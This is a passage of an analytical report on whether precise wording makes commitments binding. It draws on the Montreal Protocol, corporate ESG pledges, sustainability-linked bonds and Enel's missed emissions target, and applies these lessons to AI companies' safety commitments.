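Members have to base adjustments on scientific and technical assessments, which they must carry out at least every four years. Three expert panels prepare the assessments, covering the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the technology and cost of alternatives. A government that opposes a cut therefore has to dispute a published assessment of what the cut would achieve and whether industry could manage it.

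### How well countries complied

Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Protocol controls, and every member of the United Nations has joined. The 99% measures how much use fell, not how many countries met their limits on time. Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine warned in 1995 that they could not all meet the deadlines. The other members agreed on plans with them and linked help to their progress. Russia closed its CFC plants at the end of 2000.

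The best-known violation came to light in 2018, when scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. They traced much of the increase, about 7,000 tonnes a year, to eastern China, where factories had apparently been using the gas to make foam. China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again. The exact limit made the violation easy to prove, because nobody had to argue about how much new CFC-11 was acceptable. But national reports had missed it, and the scientists found it only because they could measure the gas in the air.

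The Protocol limits production and consumption, so CFCs can leak from old refrigerators and insulation without violating it. Its limits also exclude chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, even though some escape in the process.

### When states write in flexibility

States often avoid making promises that are hard to escape, although many people assume such promises are more credible. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of treaties and found that the typical one has an end date, as do just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80% of economic ones.

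The political scientist Barbara Koremenos's earlier work explains why. *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), a blog summary of one of her articles, describes a model in which states don't know at the start how the benefits of an agreement will be shared. In a made-up example, two countries expect a deal to produce 10 units of benefit a year for ten years. One will get nine units a year and the other will get one, but they don't yet know which.

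| | Lucky country | Unlucky country | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for ten years | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Ends after two years, then an equal split, with a renegotiation cost of 3 each | 55 | 39 | 47 |

The shorter deal is slightly worse on average but much better for the unlucky country, which might otherwise break the fixed deal or never sign it. If renegotiation cost 30 instead of 3, the unlucky country would end up with 12, hardly better than before, and the average would fall to 20. Koremenos (2005) accordingly argues in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* that states choose end dates more often when they are uncertain and dislike risk, and less often when renegotiating is expensive.

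The three treaties on substances have no end date. The two weapons treaties have much the same withdrawal clause as the nuclear ones. The Montreal Protocol deals with uncertainty in a way that suits its subject better, by letting members change its numbers without renegotiating the whole treaty. Members were unsure how fast the ozone layer was thinning, a problem that affected all of them. They dealt separately with the questions that divided them, such as who would pay, through later deadlines and a fund for developing countries.

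Escape clauses suit another kind of uncertainty, in which leaders can't be sure they will be able to resist pressure at home. The Protocol has one for methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill soil pests. Developed countries had to stop using it in 2005, except for "critical uses" that the other members approved. American strawberry growers had no equally good substitute, and that year the United States got permission to use more than a third of what it had used in 1991. The exemptions shrank, but American farmers used them for more than a decade. Although the clause delayed the end of methyl bromide use, pressure from the growers never led the United States to leave the treaty.

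### Other explanations for Montreal's success

Exact wording is only one possible reason why Montreal worked so well.

Methyl bromide supports the explanation that cheap substitutes helped the CFC phase-out succeed. The same treaty set an equally exact deadline for methyl bromide, but countries kept using it for years past that date because the alternatives were worse. The good substitutes for CFCs, though, were partly a result of the treaty. Chemical companies had cut back their research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when they saw no market for them, and resumed it in earnest once governments were about to impose limits.

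The Montreal Protocol was easier to negotiate and check because few companies made CFCs. DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In early March 1988, its chairman told US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The new evidence had led the company to go beyond the 50% cut that the treaty then required. The CFC-11 violation fits this pattern, since the producers involved were small and scattered.

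The Montreal Protocol bans trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that refused to join would lose its main suppliers. This probably does more to explain why so many countries joined than why they complied. The Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade. According to an assessment published by the WTO, these measures helped to promote universal membership, but they did not stop Syria from hiding weapons after it had joined.

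**Funding.** China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until 1991 and 1992, after the developed countries had agreed to pay the extra costs of switching to substitutes. The countries of the former Soviet bloc had the same precise deadlines as Western Europe but far less money. Several missed the deadlines and caught up with international help. Money seems to have mattered a great deal for countries that were willing to comply but poor.

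The Protocol may also have required little at first, as Downs and colleagues would suspect. According to the preamble of the 1987 *Montreal Protocol*, governments had already taken measures against some CFC emissions. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in the 1970s. This objection is much weaker for the later limits, because few governments in 1987 were planning to end CFC use by 1996.

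The Vienna Convention, which many of the same governments had signed in 1985, is the closest thing to a test of the wording. It obliged them to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, without percentages or dates, and world production of CFCs kept rising. But scientists announced the Antarctic ozone hole two months after the signing, so the Montreal Protocol had stronger evidence behind it as well as more exact wording. The exact wording probably mattered most by making the other measures workable. Customs officers could not have stopped imports of "harmful substances" without a list, and the fund could not have paid a factory to close without a figure for the tonnes to be removed.

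## Corporate climate and social pledges: principles, dated targets and bonds with penalties

Corporate pledges to pollute less and treat people better resemble AI safety commitments in that companies choose the wording and usually no law requires them to promise anything. Investors call these environmental, social and governance (ESG) pledges. Thousands of companies have made them. Some are only statements of principle, while others are contracts that cost the company money if it misses a numerical target.

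| Pledge | Wording | How binding | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Roundtable statement (2019) | Commitment to everyone a company affects | Voluntary | The company |
| UN Principles for Responsible Investment | Consider ESG issues when investing | Voluntary, with a few minimum requirements | Mostly the investor |
| Emissions targets that ended in 2020 | A percentage cut by a date | Voluntary | The company, which reports its own result |
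| Sustainability-linked bonds | A number on a date, with higher interest after a miss | Contract | Usually an outside verifier |

The more exact pledges in this table are also more binding and give the company less say in judging them. So if companies keep these pledges more often, the wording may not be the reason.

### Statements of principle

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement signed by 181 chief executives. They wrote that "we share a fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders", meaning customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. According to the Los Angeles Times article *In shocking reversal, Big Business puts the shareholder value myth in the grave* (2019), the statement buried the idea that companies exist to serve their shareholders.

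It is hard to see how a company could break this promise, since it could defend closing a factory as serving its shareholders, or keeping it open as serving its employees and the town. The law professor Luca Enriques told Fortune (2021) that the commitment was "too generic to actually benefit stakeholders".

*Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined whether companies that signed the Business Roundtable statement had changed their own rules to match it. Board Agenda's *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement mostly for show, says study* (2021) reports that the study reviewed documents from more than 130 signatories and found little change. Many companies had updated their governance guidelines since signing, but most kept language that put shareholders first. When shareholders formally asked companies to carry out the statement, most replied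 that signing it didn't require any changes. They were probably right about the text, which left companies to decide what it required.

A company's conduct is a better test than its documents. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared signatories with similar companies that had not signed. They found no evidence that the signatories treated stakeholders better, before or after signing. The signatories had broken environmental and labor laws more often than the other companies.

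Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favorable conclusion in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*. Signatories had better ESG scores than other public companies in 2019 and in later years, and they were slightly more likely to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they measure different things. Raghunandan and Rajgopal used violations of the law, while Dammann and Lawrence relied mostly on scores from a ratings company. Such scores tend to reward companies for publishing policies and targets as well as for what they do, so a company may get a high score for its promises alone. The finding on Russia is harder to dismiss, since leaving the country cost money, but the difference was small. Neither study shows that signing changed a company's behavior, and Dammann and Lawrence claim only that signing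 predicted it.

### Fund managers who signed principles

The UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment are six short promises that investors make, such as to consider ESG issues when deciding what to buy, without specifying any amounts. Gibson Brandon and colleagues found that signatories now manage half of the shares that institutional investors hold worldwide.

*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared the ESG scores of companies held by signatories with those of companies held by other investors. Outside the United States, signatories held companies with better scores. American signatories' holdings scored no better than non-signatories', and scored worse if the signatory had performed badly, served ordinary savers or joined late. Companies' scores did not improve after American signatories bought their shares.

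All of these investors signed the same text, so its wording can't explain why the American signatories behaved differently. The researchers point to commercial motives, a less developed market for ESG investing and doubts about whether American law allowed fund managers to consider anything except returns. A fund that sells to the public and has lost money has an obvious reason to want a respectable label. Because signing required almost nothing of a fund, a signature was weak evidence of what the fund would do.

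### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

A target to cut emissions 25% by 2020 is much easier to check. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had reported such a target to CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate data. The targets ran for more than three years, covered at least 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought, and called for an average cut of 24%.

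| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Stopped mentioning it before reporting a result | 320 | 31% |

The compliance rate depends on how the third group is counted. Of the 721 companies that reported a result, 88% had met their target. If every target without a reported result counts as a failure, the rate falls to 61%.

The true figure is somewhere in between. Some companies had replaced their 2020 target with a stricter one for a later year. Among those that had promised to cut their total emissions, Jiang and colleagues calculated from the companies' own figures that 63% would have missed the 2020 target. If the same was true of all 320, about 290 companies in total missed their targets and 72% met them. Jiang and colleagues also left out companies that had stopped answering the survey, some of which may have been hiding a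 failure.

The pandemic doesn't explain the silence, because only 15% of the missing targets disappeared in 2020. Finnair, for example, had stopped mentioning its 2020 target in its financial statements by that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had set two new targets, to halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

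Companies faced few consequences for admitting they had missed a target, and fewer for dropping one. Only 26 of the 88 companies that failed acknowledged it in their sustainability reports, and ten of those avoided words such as "failed" or "missed". Journalists covered three of the failures and none of the dropped targets. Jiang and colleagues found no significant sign that the companies that failed, as a group, had suffered a fall in share prices, worse press, lower environmental scores or more shareholder protests.

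The three companies that made the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three had admitted the failure. In the days around the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 6% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4% worse. Two cases prove little, since many things move share prices. But if the articles caused these losses, honest companies lost market value over their failures while silent ones didn't.

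Companies got better press and higher environmental scores after they announced their 2020 targets. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, and suggest that some of them had noticed that missing a target had no consequences.

Laws requiring companies to publish environmental information evidently did not make them report what had happened to their voluntary targets. In countries with such laws, 34% of the targets disappeared, against 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure to succeed may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. Targets disappeared less often where the press was freer and among companies whose emissions got more press coverage, which suggests that attention helps.

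### Hard targets and vague reports

Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the company missed it. An earlier study of companies in the same survey, *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016), found that companies with harder targets completed a larger share of them.

Completing part of a target should be distinguished from meeting it. A company that promises a 40% cut and achieves 30% has missed its target, while one that promises 5% and achieves 5% has met its target with a sixth of the reduction. The first company still completed three quarters of what it promised. Downs and colleagues' objection to compliance rates applies here too.

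Psychologists have found that difficult goals often make individuals try harder. The finding on hard targets doesn't show the same for companies, because a company that already knows how to cut its emissions may be more willing to set a hard target.

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) studied wording most directly, in *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions, and Reputation Risk*. They trained a language model to find passages in annual reports that make climate commitments, and to classify each as specific or unspecific. A report's "cheap talk" score is the percentage of these passages that are unspecific, so 12 out of 20 gives 60%. They scored 14,584 reports that large companies published between 2010 and 2020.

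Companies with more cheap talk had faster-growing emissions and more bad press. Companies that had joined a voluntary disclosure scheme had more cheap talk, while those that investors had pressed directly about climate had less.

The vague wording probably didn't cause the emissions. A company that has decided to close a coal plant in 2028 can put the date in its report, while one with no plan can only say that it supports the transition to a cleaner economy. Outsiders could still read a vague report as an imperfect sign that the company had little planned. The same could be true of an AI company's safety framework, which would give readers a reason to care about its wording even if better wording wouldn't change what the company does.

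### Bonds that cost more after a miss

A bond is a loan that a company takes from many investors. The company pays them interest, usually once or twice a year, and repays the loan on a fixed date. With a sustainability-linked bond, the interest rate also depends on whether the company reaches a stated target by a stated day, which I'll call the test date. If the company misses the target, it typically pays a higher rate until the bond ends. It can spend the money on anything, whereas money from a green bond has to go to environmental projects.

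The usual increase is 0.25 percentage points (25 basis points). Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, found that about 60% of the bonds with only this type of penalty used that figure, and nobody has given a clear reason for it. The average penalty was less than 12% of the interest the company was already paying.

The total penalty depends on the amount borrowed and the years left after the test, as well as the rate increase. If a company borrows €500 million for ten years and pays interest at the end of each year, a 25-basis-point increase costs it €1.25 million (500 million × 0.0025) for each year left after the test.

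| Test date | Company repays the bond | Payments at the higher rate | Total penalty for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 3 | End of year 10 | 7 | €8.75 million |
| End of year 5 | End of year 10 | 5 | €6.25 million |
| End of year 8 | End of year 10 | 2 | €2.5 million |
| End of year 8 | End of year 8 | 0 | Nothing |

All four bonds could have the same target and the same headline penalty. In the last row, the company uses a call option, a right to repay early. If it sees in year seven that it will miss the target, it can borrow elsewhere and repay the bond before the higher rate starts.

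Ul Haq and Doumbia examined when targets were tested in 208 bonds issued up to the end of 2021. Where missing the target raised the interest rate, the test came on average 57% of the way through the bond's life. In the few bonds where meeting the target lowered the rate, it came after 36%. Companies thus tended to schedule the test later when it could raise their interest payments than when it could lower them. An extra 25 basis points of penalty went with a delay of about a tenth of the bond's life, which offsets some of the increase because the higher rate applies for less time. Companies with high carbon emissions also chose later dates.

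Companies could use early repayment to avoid a penalty on only 40 of the bonds, or 19%. About 65% had some kind of call option, but most of these options applied only in the last three months or made the company pay investors all the interest they would have received. InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties* reported a similar figure from the research firm BloombergNEF, which found that companies could repay a quarter of the bonds before any penalty applied. Some contracts charge extra for repaying early with the target unmet, but Ul Haq and Doumbia found that the charge averaged only about 15 basis points, and the company pays it once instead of every year.

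These features also have innocent uses. Risky companies often insist on a right to repay early so that they can borrow more cheaply when their credit improves, and they were the most likely to have it here. Ul Haq and Doumbia could not check whether any company had used that right to escape a penalty, because the bonds were too new.

Another weakness is that an exact target can still be too easy, as the whaling quotas were. The Climate Bonds Initiative, a nonprofit, found that more than 80% of 768 bonds did not line up with global climate goals, according to InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working*.

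#### Can a company profit from missing its target?

Investors who like the idea of a sustainable bond may accept lower interest. Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability?*, matched 145 of these bonds with ordinary bonds from the same company. They estimated that the average issuer saved $7.1 million in interest and would pay a penalty of at most $4.1 million if it missed its target, which left a "free lunch" of $3 million.

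On average the linked bonds paid nine basis points less than the ordinary ones. In the example, that would save the company €450,000 a year on €500 million, or €4.5 million over ten years. A company that missed its target would lose €4.25 million overall if the test came at the end of year three, but gain €2 million if it came at the end of year eight.

Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, object that this treats the whole saving as a gift. Investors may accept lower interest partly because they could receive the penalty. If the company in the second row of the table has a 40% chance of missing its target, that chance is worth about €2.5 million to investors (0.4 × 6.25 million), so only €2 million of the €4.5 million saving is a gift. Berrada and colleagues also discuss later work by Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, who allowed for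 the chance of a penalty and found that investors gave up only one or two basis points.

Some buyers paid too much. Berrada and colleagues calculated what each bond would be worth if the company were certain to miss its target and pay the penalty, which is the most that a buyer interested only in money should pay. Companies sold 36% of the bonds for more than that, and the prices of those bonds fell in the following weeks.

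Kölbel and Lambillon found no link between the size of a sustainability-linked bond's penalty and the interest the company saved, and that a company's first such bond saved it much more than later ones. Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq similarly found that lenders cared whether there was a penalty clause but not how large the penalty was. If buyers won't pay more for a strict contract, a company has little reason to write one.

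### Enel's missed target

The Italian power company Enel made these bonds popular in 2019 and became their largest corporate issuer. Its most important measure is the greenhouse gas its power stations emit per kilowatt-hour. Enel's *Sustainability-Linked Financing Report* lists ten bonds that were tied to cutting this to 148 grams by the end of 2023.

Enel emitted 214 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2020. That rose to 229 grams in 2022, as the war in Ukraine cut off Russian gas and Europe burned more coal. In 2023 it fell 30%, to 160 grams, but Enel still missed its 148-gram target by 12 grams.

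Enel blamed the energy crisis, but the contracts made no exception for this, and the interest on all ten bonds rose by 25 basis points, according to IPE, a magazine for pension funds. The five euro bonds show how much the end date matters.

| Amount borrowed | Ends | Extra interest per year | Years at the higher rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1.25 billion | November 2025 | €3.1 million | 1 | €3.1 million |
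| €1.25 billion | May 2026 | €3.1 million | 2 | €6.3 million |
| €1 billion | June 2027 | €2.5 million | 3 | €7.5 million |
| €1 billion | May 2029 | €2.5 million | 5 | €12.5 million |
| €1.25 billion | June 2030 | €3.1 million | 6 | €18.8 million |

The first and last bonds have the same size, target and penalty rate, but missing the target cost six times as much on the last one. Including the five bonds in dollars, the total cost is about €83 million, the figure in Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. Enel had also tied a €13.5 billion credit line to the same target, but with a penalty of only five basis points (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

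For Enel, €83 million over several years is not much. It generated roughly 200 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, so the 12 extra grams per kilowatt-hour came to about 2.5 million tonnes of greenhouse gas, and the penalty was around €33 a tonne. European power companies paid more than twice that per tonne for emissions permits. If the cost of permits had not led Enel to burn less fuel, the bond penalty alone was unlikely to do so.

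But Enel could not let the target disappear, because it had to publish the figure, which an outside auditor, KPMG, checked. Everyone could see that day that Enel had missed its target of 148 with a figure of 160. Jo Richardson of the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a think tank, told IPE (2025) that without these bonds some companies might not be reporting their progress to investors at all. The reporting is still imperfect, and GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* criticises one Peruvian issuer for "very limited recent reporting".

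#### Who gained from the miss

The affected bonds rose by 0.59% more than Enel's other bonds, because their owners would now get more interest. Some analysts welcomed this because a missed target showed that the targets had not all been easy, and because the extra interest protected investors against the risks of investing in a company that was slow to cut emissions. But the people best placed to press Enel to meet its target made money when it failed, and many responsible investors avoid these bonds for that reason.

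Enel also owed the same penalty for missing its target by 12 grams as it would have owed for missing by 80, and reaching 148 grams a month later would not have lowered the interest rate. Erik Bennike of the Danish pension fund PensionDanmark told IPE that companies might get discouraged after a miss. Enel reduced this problem by tying other bonds to targets for 2024, 2025, 2030 and 2040, so it still had targets ahead after missing one.

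Enel's *Statement on KPI#1* gives the figure for the end of 2025 as 97 grams, far below that year's target of 130. One of its older bonds, from 2019, requires 125 grams by 2030. Enel beat that target five years early, so the bond now only gives it a reason to keep the figure from rising back above 125. Enel tightened its public goal for 2030 twice, first to 82 grams and then to 72, but the bond's target is still 125.

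Even this careful measure, which doesn't let Enel subtract carbon credits, for example, can improve without helping the climate, because it covers only power stations that Enel owns. Suppose a company makes 100 billion kilowatt-hours a year, 30 billion of them from gas at 400 grams each and the rest from wind and water. Its average is 120 grams. If it sells a third of its gas plants, its average falls to 89 grams, even if those plants go on burning the same gas. Enel sold fossil-fuel plants in Russia and Argentina in these years, although companies have many reasons to sell.

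### The end of the boom

Companies issued roughly $100 billion of these bonds in 2021. In the first quarter of 2026, European companies issued €0.52 billion, almost 90% less than a year earlier, according to AFME's *ESG Finance Report 1Q26* (2026). Enel itself sold $4.5 billion of ordinary bonds in September 2025 and said it "no longer needs" bonds with targets, according to PV Tech's *Enel issues US$4.5 billion bond, says it 'no longer needs' sustainability financing* (2025).

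Sustainable Investor's *Missed Targets Show a Debt Market in Transition* attributes the decline to accusations of greenwashing and doubts about whether the bonds change anything. The discount that Kölbel and Lambillon found had also vanished by 2022, and a company that gets no discount has little reason to accept the risk of a penalty. Most of the penalties came later, so they are a less likely explanation. Four of the 17 bonds that Richardson's institute checked in 2024 had missed their targets, and Air France-KLM and the hotel group Accor have missed theirs since. Whatever their reasons, companies were free to stop issuing the bonds.

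### Pledges and the companies that make them

The strongest evidence that an exact pledge changes conduct comes from Berrada and colleagues, who compared companies that issued linked bonds with companies that didn't, before and after the bonds came out. Afterward, the issuers cut their emissions, relative to their size, about seven percentage points a year faster than the other companies, a large difference given that the average cut was about 6%.

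Comparing the change in each group removes some of the selection effect. If issuers had always been cleaner or improved faster, the comparison would subtract that difference. It can't correct for plans companies had already made. A company that has just decided to replace its coal plants expects its emissions to fall, so this is a good time to sell a bond with a penalty that applies only if they don't. The decision to replace the plants would then have caused both the bond and the fall in emissions.

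The small size of the penalties supports this explanation. A company that could still gain financially after missing its target would be unlikely to transform its business to avoid the penalty. The most natural reading is that many issuers were going to cut their emissions anyway, and that the bond at most kept them to that plan. Reputation could also explain some of the effect, as could the attention finance directors give a number once it appears in a contract.

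The comparison gives a clearer answer for the Business Roundtable statement, because there was no improvement to explain. The evidence on the 2020 targets is weaker in this respect. Companies with such targets were larger and had better environmental records than others in the survey, and Jiang and colleagues compared them only with each other. Their study shows how many companies met their targets, but not how much those companies would have cut emissions without any.

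### What AI companies could borrow

Like companies that made climate pledges, AI companies have been rewarded for announcing promises and free to stop mentioning them. OpenAI never published how much of its computing power went to the research it had promised 20% to. Anthropic keeps an archive of its old goals, which makes it much harder for one to disappear, even when the company changes or retires it. The emissions study suggests that a public list of every dated promise and its result would be more useful than another round of promises. This is the easiest lesson to apply, and someone other than the companies could keep the list.

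In principle, an AI company could also issue a bond with a penalty. It could promise lenders that outside testers will get at least 30 days with each new model before release, and agree to pay more interest if they don't. An auditor could easily check this. With a penalty of 25 basis points, a $5 billion bond would cost the company an extra $12.5 million a year after a breach, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. The bond would have the same loopholes, so compliance would need to be checked early, and the company would need to give up the right to repay before the check.

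Applying this approach to AI is difficult because AI risk has no standard unit of measurement. A gram of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, so Enel can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns, using published rules, and KPMG can repeat the calculation and get nearly the same answer. Thirty days of testing is a measure of effort, and a lender can't learn from it what the testers found.

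Measuring results doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose a company promises that no more than 1% of attempts to get past its model's safeguards will succeed. In March, testers succeed in 5 of 1,000 attempts, and the company meets its target. In April, someone finds a better trick, and 80 of 1,000 attempts on the same model succeed. The contract would have to specify which attacks count. The company would want a fixed list, which its engineers could prepare for, and the lenders would want the newest attacks, which would make the target impossible to plan for.

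Harm from AI can also be more sudden than harm from emissions. Missing an emissions target by 8% causes roughly 8% more damage than meeting it would, and a company can make up for some of it by cutting more the following year. An AI model that gives someone the means to make a biological weapon could do most of its damage at once. A higher interest rate for the next six years would be a poor remedy, especially since the money would go to the lenders and not to the people harmed. Interest-rate penalties are better suited to routine safety work, such as testing on time, reporting incidents and paying for security.

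Some companies without a good measure of their own tied their bonds to an outside score. The Polish refiner Orlen linked two bonds to its ESG rating and paid more when the rating missed its target. An AI company could do the same with a rating of its safety practices, such as SaferAI's. But bond issuers have moved away from ESG ratings, because investors doubted their accuracy and could not see how the raters reached them. Investors would have the same doubts about a safety score. The borrower and lenders would also have to find a scorer that had not worked for the company. SaferAI, for example, has worked for G42.
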